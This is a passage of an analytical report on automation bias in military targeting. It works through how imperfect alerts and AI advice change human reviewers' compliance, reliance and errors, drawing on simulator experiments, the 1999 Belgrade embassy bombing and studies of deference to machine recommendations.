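When an operator has only the alert to go on, Botzer and colleagues' rule is to act on it if doing so has the better expected outcome. In the example, 49 alerts are false for every 18 that are correct, so holding fire on every flagged target is right if striking an invalid target is more than 2.7 times as bad as losing a valid one. Most people would probably put the ratio higher than that, in which case it is right to obey every alert even though nearly three in four are false.

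Operators often disregard such alerts all the same, and they may also stop checking the cases in which the alert is silent. The combination is dangerous. A reviewer who no longer checks silent cases catches an invalid target only if the alert flags it and the reviewer then acts on the alert. Fewer invalid targets slip through than before only if:

hit rate × compliance > unaided catch rate

With a hit rate of 90% and an unaided catch rate of 50%, the reviewer must act on more than 56% of correct alerts for the force to strike fewer invalid targets than it would with no alert. If the reviewer acts on only half, the force strikes 11 of the 20 invalid targets, one more than with no alert. If the hit rate were 40%, the alert would flag only eight invalid targets. Even a reviewer who obeyed every alert would let the other 12 through, so no level of compliance could make up for the checks the reviewer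 had stopped making.

A skilled reviewer's performance can fall further with alerts. Someone who catches 80% of invalid targets unaided would have to act on at least 89% of alerts from the better system to do as well as before.

The outcome changes if the reviewer keeps checking every target. Suppose this reviewer still catches half of the invalid targets that the alert has not already led them to hold. The next table compares the two habits. It assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, that the reviewer can't tell true alerts from false ones, and that the reviewer never rejects a valid target unless an alert flags it. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

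| Reviewer's habit | Hit rate | Alerts acted on | Invalid targets struck | Valid targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert, checks everything | – | – | 10 | 0 |
| Stops checking silent cases | 90% | All | 2 | 49 |
| Stops checking silent cases | 90% | Half | 11 | 24.5 |
| Stops checking silent cases | 40% | All | 12 | 49 |
| Keeps checking everything | 90% | All | 1 | 49 |
| Keeps checking everything | 90% | Half | 5.5 | 24.5 |
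| Keeps checking everything | 40% | All | 6 | 49 |

If a reviewer keeps checking every case, even the weak alert prevents some unlawful strikes, but the force also loses the valid targets shown in the last column. With the better alert and full compliance, it gives up between five and six valid targets for every invalid one it spares. The ratio is far worse near the break-even point, where a reviewer who has stopped checking cases without an alert and acts on 56% of alerts loses about 27 valid targets and prevents almost no unlawful strikes.

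Checking targets the alert hasn't flagged is tedious, and with the better alert it achieves little. The reviewer must examine 933 targets to catch one more invalid one, and could reasonably decide to spend the time elsewhere. With the weaker alert, the same effort catches six. But an operator could work for weeks without noticing the difference between the alerts. Nearly all the targets are valid, so an unflagged target is valid 99.8% of the time with the better alert and 98.7% with the weaker one.

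Reviewers may also become only slightly less careful when there is no alert. If they always obey the weaker alert, it does harm only when their catch rate on cases without an alert falls from 50% to below about 17%. Some people stay watchful. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students searched blurry images for a digit and chose to look again more often when the system had reported no target than when it had reported one. But half of their images contained the target, so they had much more reason to doubt a report of no target than a reviewer whose cases without an alert are almost always valid.

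A reviewer can also use the alert to decide which targets to verify, and then judge those on the evidence. This helps only if the check improves, because a check that catches half of the invalid targets would catch nine among the 67 flagged, fewer than the reviewer found unaided. The improvement has to come from the time saved, which lets the reviewer spend about 15 times as long on each case. If the longer check recognised 90% of the invalid flagged targets and cleared 80% of the valid ones, the force would strike about four invalid targets and lose about ten valid ones. If the reviewer obeyed every alert, the force would strike only two invalid targets but lose 49 valid ones. Which result is preferable depends again on how much harm each kind of error does.

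### When the alert and the target list share data

All of these figures assume that the alert has the same chance of flagging every invalid target. This assumption fails if the alert and the target proposal draw on the same faulty record. Suppose a database lists a school as a barracks. Software that consults the database proposes the building as a target, and an alert that consults the same database cannot distinguish it from a real barracks. The alert's sensitivity to this kind of error is therefore zero, and it will flag the school only as often as it flags real barracks.

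Suppose that 12 of the 20 invalid targets in the example come from outdated records of this kind. The alert still flags 90% of the other eight, but only 5% of these 12, so it catches about 7.8 of the 20, a real hit rate of 39%. If a reviewer with current video could have caught half of the invalid targets unaided, but accepts every unflagged target as valid, the reviewer will catch fewer with the alert than without it, despite its advertised hit rate of 90%. A reviewer who consults only the same database is no safeguard either, because that reviewer relies on the same outdated records.

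Testing may not reveal the problem. If developers use the database to decide which test cases are valid targets, they will count the school as one and score the lack of an alert as a correct rejection. Suppliers may not take responsibility for such errors either. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it "is not responsible for the underlying data", according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

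NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how several checks can provide no more protection than one. An intelligence officer had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the coordinates. CIA director George Tenet testified that every database with an entry for the embassy placed it at the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. In what Tenet called a "circular process", reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same mistaken information.

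Tenet's explanation for the outdated address suggests that the problem is common. Intelligence agencies build these databases to catalogue targets, and they give relatively little attention to embassies and other places that nobody plans to attack. An alert that searches for protected sites may therefore depend on some of the worst-maintained records in the system.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the Pentagon's targeting doctrine still names one database, created in the 1980s, as the national source for all target lists and no-strike lists. Comparing the two kinds of list can show where they contradict each other, but not where the database is wrong about a site, as it was about the school at Minab.

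A warning about a record's age avoids part of this difficulty because it requires only the date of the last review, not knowledge of what has changed since. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, US systems attached such warnings to some Iranian targets, but commanders set them aside. Another remedy is to check the target list against a source that was not used to compile it. The Los Angeles Times mentions an automatic comparison with public maps such as Google's, which could flag discrepancies for a person to examine.

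A second source can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first, but its errors must be different. Public maps might or might not have saved the embassy in Belgrade. Tenet said investigators later found some that showed its new address and others that did not, including maps the Yugoslav government had produced after the move.

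## How operators respond to alerts that are sometimes wrong

The examples so far have assumed that a reviewer acts on every alert, or on half of them. Real operators adjust to an alert's errors. After enough false alarms they may respond slowly or not at all, and after enough misses they may stop trusting that no alert means no problem. Most of the evidence comes from simulators in which students watch for equipment faults or collisions, not civilians, while doing another job. As in targeting, the alert is sometimes wrong and the operator has too little time to check everything.

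### The cry-wolf effect and distrust of silence

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots each flew a simulated drone on nine missions. The pilots' main job was to fly to a target, circle it and answer a question about it, such as what weapons stood beside a building. On the way they searched the ground for small camouflaged objects and watched a set of gauges for system failures. Each pilot faced ten failures.

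One group of pilots had no alert, and another had an audio alert that was always right. The remaining pilots had an alert that was right 60% of the time. For some it made three false alarms and one miss, and for the others one false alarm and three misses. The researchers told these pilots which kind of error would be more common, but not how often the alert would be wrong.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
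|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged objects found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Every group caught every failure when the pilots had little else to do. The groups differed when a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting something on the ground. Pilots who had heard many false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then about seven more to confirm that the failure was real. Psychologists call this loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect. Each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so a slow pilot could easily fail to respond before it ended.

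Misses instead lowered reliance, or pilots' trust that silence meant nothing had failed. When the miss-prone alert sounded, pilots looked at the gauges within four seconds, as fast as those with the perfect alert. But they spent three times as much of their viewing time on the gauges. They also found fewer of the camouflaged objects, although this difference was not statistically significant. Despite the extra watching, they still missed 42% of the failures that occurred while they were busy.

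Busy pilots did much worse with either faulty alert than with no alert. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large. A reviewer who acted on fewer than half of correct alerts and didn't check unflagged targets would fall below the 56% break-even point in the earlier example.

### Why false alarms can damage both responses

The pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect one, even though false alarms should in principle affect only compliance. If an alert sounds too often but misses almost nothing, an operator has good reason to doubt it when it sounds but not when it is silent.

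Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with aids that made far more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Half of the 80 trials included a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss-prone aid caught only eight failures and gave no false alarms. Again, the students knew which kind of error to expect.

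Students with the miss-prone aid reacted to its alerts as quickly as students with a perfect aid did, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.7 seconds to respond to a correct alert, compared with 0.9 seconds for students who had to spot the failure without an aid. They also kept watching the gauge unnecessarily. Their average error on the joystick task before any alert sounded was 243, while students with a perfect aid or none averaged no more than 131. False alarms therefore harmed both the response to alerts and reliance on the aid when it was silent, while misses harmed only reliance.

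Distrust did not make these students immune to the aid's mistakes, either. They wrongly agreed with 35% of its false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that the students watched the gauge more because false alarms are easier to notice than misses, and so give the operator a low opinion of the whole system. The students might instead have studied the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert, since the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. The researchers doubt this because early looks should have made the responses faster, and they were slower.

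Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made false alarms and misses equally noticeable to test whether false alarms do extra damage because they are conspicuous. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to false alarms or to misses, which gives the idea some support. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one, as the simple theory predicts. This does not show that false alarms leave reliance unchanged, since both aids could have lowered it below what it would be with a dependable aid.

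In targeting, either kind of error may be hard to notice. An operator who holds fire because of a false warning may never learn that the target was valid. One who approves a strike because no warning appeared may learn of the mistake only from a later damage assessment, if at all. In Dixon's experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show students whether their answer was right. Without such feedback, operators may come to judge the alert by how often it matches their own judgment, which would make them most likely to dismiss a correct alert when their own judgment is wrong. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

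Some alerts with many false alarms are still useful. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots using the looser of the two collision alerts described earlier distinguished real conflicts from harmless encounters much better than pilots using the stricter one (d′ of 3.4, compared with 1.9) and also flew more accurately. The two alerts were tested in separate experiments with 12 pilots each, and the size of the gain puzzled the researchers. About 70% of the looser alert's warnings were correct, compared with 56% in Dixon's experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to alerts that are mostly false, as the invented alert in the last section is.

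### Is there a minimum reliability?

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time does more harm than good. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, analyzed 12 experiments more formally and put the break-even point at 65%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the true figure could be far lower.

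Later work has not settled on how reliable an aid must be to help. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues asked people to recognise types of vehicle, a task closer to targeting than watching gauges is. They found that the aid stopped making a difference at about 55% reliability, and that even at 50% the harm was not statistically significant. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still cites a threshold of 70–75%.

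Wickens and Colcombe note that people often keep using an aid after it has become too unreliable to help them, so a bad aid can do harm even though people are free to ignore it. One likely reason they keep using it is that it frees attention for other work. The break-even point should therefore depend on how busy people are and how well they would do alone, and is unlikely to be the same for every job.

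These estimates also use overall accuracy, which depends heavily on how many easy cases the tester includes. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed a tool that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts between aircraft. The tool's reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs that it had rightly ignored, but below the interval when they counted none, so this choice could determine whether the tool passed.

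For rare events, this makes the 70% rule close to useless. The invented alert, at 94.9%, is well above the threshold even though most of its warnings are false. A threshold for positive predictive value would be more useful to a commander, but Rein and colleagues could not find one. Across their 12 experiments, the benefit people got from the aid had no statistically reliable relationship with positive predictive value, hit rate or false-alarm rate.

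The evidence is more favourable for aids whose reliability is well above the disputed range. Bartlett and McCarley (*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*) found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability both improved people's ability to detect a signal. But the recent studies they build on found that people with an aid do much worse than they could if they made the best use of its advice.

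### Checking a doubtful alert

Operators can sometimes check an alert instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. A targeting officer, for example, may be able to look at the video again or ask for more. Wiczorek and Meyer cite experiments in which people using a system with many false alarms checked most alerts against the raw data when they could, instead of ignoring them. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be partly a product of experiments that gave people no good way to check.

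In a digit-search experiment, people's willingness to check depended on what they thought was at stake. Some of the 72 students believed they were screening for cancer, while others believed they were sorting two types of tissue. They saw each image for one second along with the system's verdict, and could give up two points to see it for three more seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it corrected a wrong answer more than one time in ten.

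For one group of students, the system's "target" verdicts were right only 60% of the time and its "no target" verdicts 80% of the time. These students checked more than any others after both verdicts under the cancer story, but checked least under the tissue story. The story made little difference to how much students checked if their system was miss-prone or evenly balanced.

An alert with many false alarms can thus make people either more careful or more careless. The stakes in targeting are obvious, which is a reason to hope that operators will be more careful. But in the experiment a check took three seconds and was always available, whereas an operator who needs to find out whether a lorry carries water may have to redirect a drone.

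The students trusted silence less than alarms even with the balanced system, where both were equally likely to be right. Wiczorek and Meyer think that people mind a miss more than a false alarm, and so expect a system's silence to be more reliable. Danger alone can't explain this, because the same difference appeared under the tissue story, in which neither mistake was worse than the other. The task may have contributed, since the students were still, in effect, looking for a hidden digit.

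Such suspicion of silence would be valuable in an operator about to approve a strike with no warning on the screen, but it may not arise. An operator whose job is to find launchers may regard an escaped launcher as a miss and a struck water tanker as a false alarm. The same aversion to misses would then encourage the operator to strike. The results from gauges and hidden digits apply to invalid-target alerts only if operators see finding invalid targets as part of their job.

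### Where an alert directs attention

An alert that marks one place on a screen affects what people see elsewhere on it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, recruiting 112 professional airport screeners and analysing the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything it classified as a bomb. It framed 75% of the bombs and wrongly framed something harmless in about 7% of the other bags.

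Each screener saw 32 wrong frames, but the groups saw them in different kinds of bags. One group saw them only in bags with nothing forbidden inside, and another only in bags that had a gun or knife somewhere else in the image. A third group saw half of them in each kind of bag.

Screeners who saw misplaced frames missed about eight percentage points more of the knives. The effect was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to spot. Every group detected at least 90% of the bombs. The screeners usually recognised that a misplaced frame was wrong, so they were not deferring to the machine. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame.

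For the group that saw only misplaced frames, every framed bag contained a bomb, a gun or a knife, so a frame around something harmless meant there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. These screeners had not been told this, but they were better than the others at rejecting wrong frames, which suggests that some had noticed the pattern. They still missed more knives than the group with no misplaced frames.

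Earlier studies found larger effects. Huegli and colleagues describe one in which students searching grey X-ray images missed most of the knives when the cue pointed elsewhere. In cueing studies by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, soldiers missed objects that had no cue, even though these were more dangerous than the cued ones.

Mistakes by the bomb detector made the screeners worse at finding knives. Similarly, an alert for one kind of problem could make an operator worse at noticing another. An operator who examines and correctly dismisses a warning about the lorry may be less likely to see the family sheltering behind the next wall. For airports, Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every framed bag for a second inspection and having the first screener still search the whole image.

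### Yes-or-no alerts and graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert is the same whether the software's estimated probability of a problem is very high or barely above the threshold. A graded alert has several levels, such as red for a probable problem and amber for a possible one.

Of the invented alert's 67 warnings, 22 would also have passed the strict threshold in the earlier table, and 14 of those 22 are correct. Only four of the other 45 are correct. A graded version could show the first group in red and the second in amber, so the reviewer would know that a red warning is right 64% of the time and an amber one 9% of the time. The reviewer could hold fire on red and make a quick check on amber. However, reviewers might learn to ignore amber warnings, and would then miss four of the 18 invalid targets that the alert had found.

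Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, tested graded alerts in a simple simulation of weapon release. One hundred students performed two drone-flying tasks and used an automated aid to decide whether to release a weapon. Their decisions were most accurate with graded alerts, specifically when the aid was prone to false alarms. Grading should help most in that case because it separates the stronger warnings from many weak ones.

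Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found no benefit from adding a "maybe" level between the two levels of their collision alert (sounding or silent). Pilots did not detect conflicts any better with the extra level, and it sometimes slowed them down when flying was difficult.

The alert counts from the two experiments suggest a reason. The top level of the graded alert was right 81% of the time in one experiment and 71% in the other, close to the plain alert's 78% and 72%. The "maybe" level was right about half the time, but about half of all encounters were conflicts anyway, so pilots could learn almost nothing from it. Grading can't help unless the levels differ usefully in what they predict, and a developer can check this from test data before anyone uses the alert.

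### How habits change with practice

The space-capsule experiments gave only weak evidence that people grow careless as an aid proves reliable. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found a much clearer change in less than 20 minutes of trials. Forty-one students steered a drifting circle with a joystick while checking sets of four photographs for a human figure, which counted as a threat. They could see only one task at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" for each set, and the student could accept the announcement or switch screens to check.

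The aid missed 11 of the 32 threats. Its "danger" verdicts were right 70% of the time and its "safe" verdicts 84%. The students had to discover the aid's accuracy for themselves. They followed 29% of "danger" verdicts without looking at the photographs in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. For "safe" verdicts, the share rose from 44% to 65%.

These averages conceal a split between students. By the end, most responded to each kind of verdict in nearly the same way every time. The number who followed "danger" unchecked more than 90% of the time rose from four to 16, and the number who did so for "safe" rose from eight to 20. The number who followed the aid unchecked less than 10% of the time did not grow, and this group includes both students who ignored the aid and students who checked every verdict. The experiment therefore shows a drift towards accepting verdicts unchecked, but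 not towards ignoring the aid.

The students had an incentive to check less, because checking took time away from steering and a quick answer about the photographs earned more points than a slow one. As they checked less, their steering scores rose by almost 30% while their scores for detecting threats stayed about the same, so a student looking at the scores would have concluded that checking was a waste of time.

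Targeting staff whose superiors count the targets they process face a similar incentive. Their output is the equivalent of the steering score, and it is visible every day. If they accept the absence of an alert without checking, they will occasionally strike an invalid target, and they may never hear about it. Schuler and Yang cite an earlier review in which people who could not check were much more likely to settle into an all-or-nothing habit. Being able to check is evidently not enough to prevent that habit, since every student in this experiment could do so.

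### When invalid targets are rare

The problems these alerts were meant to catch were common in these experiments. Failures occurred in half of Dixon's trials, threats in about a third of Schuler and Yang's, and forbidden items in 24% of the airport images. Forbidden items are extremely rare at a real checkpoint, and the invented target list has a base rate of 2%.

Imperfect alerts probably do more harm when the problems they warn about are rare, for two reasons. First, Huegli and colleagues cite research on visual search in which people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear, and they expect misplaced frames to do more harm at real checkpoints than in their experiment. Second, a larger share of alerts is false when problems are rare, and Wickens and Colcombe expect this to strengthen the cry-wolf effect. If invalid targets were rare, an operator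 would therefore be less likely to spot one unaided and less likely to believe an alert about it. Both expectations are extrapolations, because neither experiment varied how often the problem occurred.

Airports counter the effect by making forbidden items appear more often. Software inserts stored images of weapons into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. Together with undercover tests, this raises the share of bags that seem to contain something forbidden to between 2% and 4%. A targeting staff could likewise add known invalid targets to its review queue, provided no test case could ever reach a weapon.

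## Experiments on machine advice in targeting decisions

Experiments with gauges, hidden digits and airport bags only approximate targeting decisions. A handful of others come closer by asking people whether a picture shows enemies or civilians, whether an aircraft is friendly, or whether to approve a strike. Their results seem to conflict, but some of the conflict disappears when the results are expressed in the same units, because the experiments measured different things. People playing a drone-warfare game changed most of the judgements that a robot disputed. Officer cadets identifying aircraft seldom followed wrong advice. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from human officers.

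### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built their game around a memory task. On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale pictures of places, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a civilian one. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them after any trial whether they had been right.

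The robot's script described it as programmed to process images but fallible, and stressed that the decision was the participant's. The robot agreed with the participant's first answer in a randomly chosen half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the answer was correct.

The first experiment had 135 participants. About half faced a life-sized robot and the rest saw a projected one, which made no difference to how often they deferred. When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred more often. In a second experiment, which compared virtual robots that looked more or less human, the reversal rate was 67.3%, and participants trusted the most humanlike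 robot modestly more than the least humanlike one.

Before hearing the robot, participants in the first experiment were right in 72.1% of trials. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. These figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken. But they started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Of every 1,000 disputed answers, about 721 would have been right at first, and participants would have spoiled 383 of those while correcting 200 of the 279 wrong ones. Deferring to the robot therefore introduced nearly twice as many errors as it corrected.

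Participants were more willing to call off a strike on the robot's advice than to launch one. Those who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to change their identification, or their decision about the missile, than those who first thought they had seen enemies. In the stories about engines and reactors, Skitka's students instead favoured whichever source called for action. A reluctance to kill, even in a game, may outweigh that preference. If it does, operators may heed a warning that a target is civilian more readily than a recommendation to strike. Australian experiments with labelled targets test this possibility more directly.

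When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by an average of 16%, although its opinions were random and carried no information. When it disagreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence fell by about 9%. A machine's agreement can therefore make a strike seem better supported than it is.

### How much deference a disagreement justifies

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. Whether the word is fair depends on what the participants could have known, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to test it. Let p be the chance that a person's first answer is right and q the chance that the adviser's is. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, then after a disagreement:

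chance that the person is right = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

The table applies this to a participant who is right 72% of the time.

| How often the participant thinks the robot is right | Chance that the participant's disputed answer is right | Better guess |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | Own answer |
| 60% | 63% | Own answer |
| 72% | 50% | Neither |
| 80% | 39% | The robot's |
| 90% | 22% | The robot's |

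The top row describes the real robot, whose disagreement gave participants no reason to change anything. But a participant who believed the robot was exactly as good as they were should have been 50% confident in each answer after a disagreement. It was also reasonable for that participant to feel more confident after an agreement, because the chance that two equally good judges are right rises from 72% to 87% when they agree.

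Participants had almost no way to tell how accurate the robot was. Without feedback, their only statistical clue was how often it disagreed with them. Two independent judges who are each right 72% of the time disagree in about 40% of trials, while a person and a random robot disagree in 50%. Over 12 trials, that means about five disagreements on average versus six. Six disagreements are only about 1.3 times as likely with a random robot as with one as accurate as the participant, which is far too small a difference to show that the robot is random.

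The pattern of reversals also looks fairly sensible. On a 100-point scale, participants' initial confidence averaged 66 for the disputed answers they kept and 49 for those they changed. Someone who thinks an adviser is as accurate as they are on average should give way whenever they feel less sure than usual, which might be about half the time. The participants gave way 58% of the time.

"Overtrust" therefore accurately describes the outcome, since people followed the robot more than its accuracy warranted, but it is weaker as a criticism of their reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that people had no reasonable way of avoiding, so on their view this might not count as automation bias at all. A targeting officer who knows nothing about an aid's track record is in much the same position, and the remedy is to give the officer that record.

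This defence justifies changing one's mind about a picture, but not firing a missile. A participant who puts the chance of civilians at 50% is in serious doubt, and the law resolves doubt in the civilian's favour, so the right response is to hold fire whether the participant or the robot said "enemy". An operator might want to be 95% sure before firing. If they first took the people for civilians, with a 72% chance of being right, they could be that sure only if they believed the robot was right about 98% of the time. Nothing in the robot's introduction supported such a belief, yet some participants fired in that situation.

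### Knowing a little about AI

Deference also depends on what people believe about AI in general. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

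After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The five easier rounds showed enough of all three features to identify the aircraft, while the harder rounds could hide one feature completely. Participants gave a first answer, usually received advice from a supposed team member, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right, so every kind of adviser was wrong about half the time.

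Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much because they overrate their own understanding (the Dunning–Kruger effect), and people who know a lot to have a better idea of when to check its advice. The results broadly followed this pattern. Participants with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected what participants did.

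If the same curve describes how one person changes over time, a brief introduction to AI could turn a sceptical operator into an over-trusting one, and only further training would correct it. The survey can't establish that, because it compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned. Its measure of AI background also reflected exposure more than understanding. It combined how much people had heard about AI, how much they had used it, and their answers to two factual questions. The questions counted for only a fifth of the total because just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered them correctly.

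### Cadets and civilians

Future officers might be more prone to automation bias than other people, because they expect to fight at a speed that leaves little time for doubt, or less prone, because they train to make decisions with serious consequences. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

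In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. A statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice gave higher rates of 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The model adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it.

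The lower pair of figures has a misleading denominator. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The 3.9% is 20 errors in 516 trials, which must be nearly all of those rounds, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. If the advice was wrong in half of them, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 opportunities, or 7.8%. The same correction gives the civilians 143 errors in about 796 opportunities, or 18.0%. Both corrected rates are close to the model's and better measure how often people follow wrong advice.

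The same problem undermines the study's finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protects cadets from the bias does not reduce aversion. But the cadets' 229 "rejections" would make up about 89% of the rounds in which they received correct advice, and the civilians' 718 about 90%. The cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, so in many of these rounds they had probably given the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted keeping a right answer as rejecting the advice that confirmed it.

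Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer. A bigger problem is that the measure includes rounds without any disagreement. Calculating a true rate of aversion would require the number of rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Without that number, the comparison supports the claim that cadets make fewer commission errors, but not that cadets and civilians are equally averse to good advice.

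### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI protected the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. Greater skill at the task may also have protected them. In practice the civilians identified 52% of aircraft correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Under the Bayesian test, someone who is guessing should follow any adviser they believe to be better than chance, while a cadet who is right 77% of the time should defer only to a very good one.

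The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill poorly. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The civilians' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, so most of the variation among them was probably luck. Adjusting for these scores would therefore remove only a small part of any real difference in skill.

The groups also differed in how accurate they thought AI was. Among civilians, those who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by seven. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it, but their beliefs about its accuracy gave them less reason to expect the machine to be right when they disagreed with it. Participants answered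 these questions after the task, so some cadets may have become more sceptical because they had just caught the adviser making mistakes.

Comparing the two groups is also difficult because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge had not changed much in between and that identifying aircraft does not depend on it. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy, where 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey.

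Background in AI did not predict errors in the statistical model, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. This result doesn't refute the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, because the model tested for a steady rise or fall and could miss a pattern in which errors first rise with knowledge and then level off or fall.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory it would be a sensible response. In the experiment, though, both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Telling trained people that a system has been extensively tested can therefore sway them even when the system is no more accurate than one still in testing.

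### The same errors in the same units

The 58.3% of answers that Holbrook's participants reversed is not directly comparable with the 3.9% of trials in which cadets followed wrong advice. The 58.3% includes reversals that corrected a mistake, and it leaves out every trial without a disagreement. The next table counts only harmful reversals, in which someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and divides them by three different totals.

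| Harmful reversals as a share of | Holbrook's first experiment | West Point cadets | Civilians in the aircraft task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials with AI advice | 19% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice | 38% | 8% | 18% |
| Trials in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer | 53% | 8–10% | 18–35% |

The bottom row gives ranges for the aircraft task because the figures depend on how many first answers were right. The low end assumes that all were right, and the high end that participants did no better than in practice. In every row, people in Holbrook's experiment gave way to the machine about five times as often as the cadets. That gap is still large, but it is a third of the gap in the headline figures.

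For a commander, the bottom row describes the reviewer. It shows how often someone who has correctly judged a target invalid reverses that judgment because of the machine's advice. The middle row describes both the reviewer and the task, because it also depends on how many invalid targets people recognise unaided. The top row depends on these factors and on how often the machine is wrong.

None of the rows covers omission errors. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment did not test whether they would have treated an adviser's silence as reassurance. Holbrook's experiment did not test this either, because the robot was never silent.

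### When the source is human

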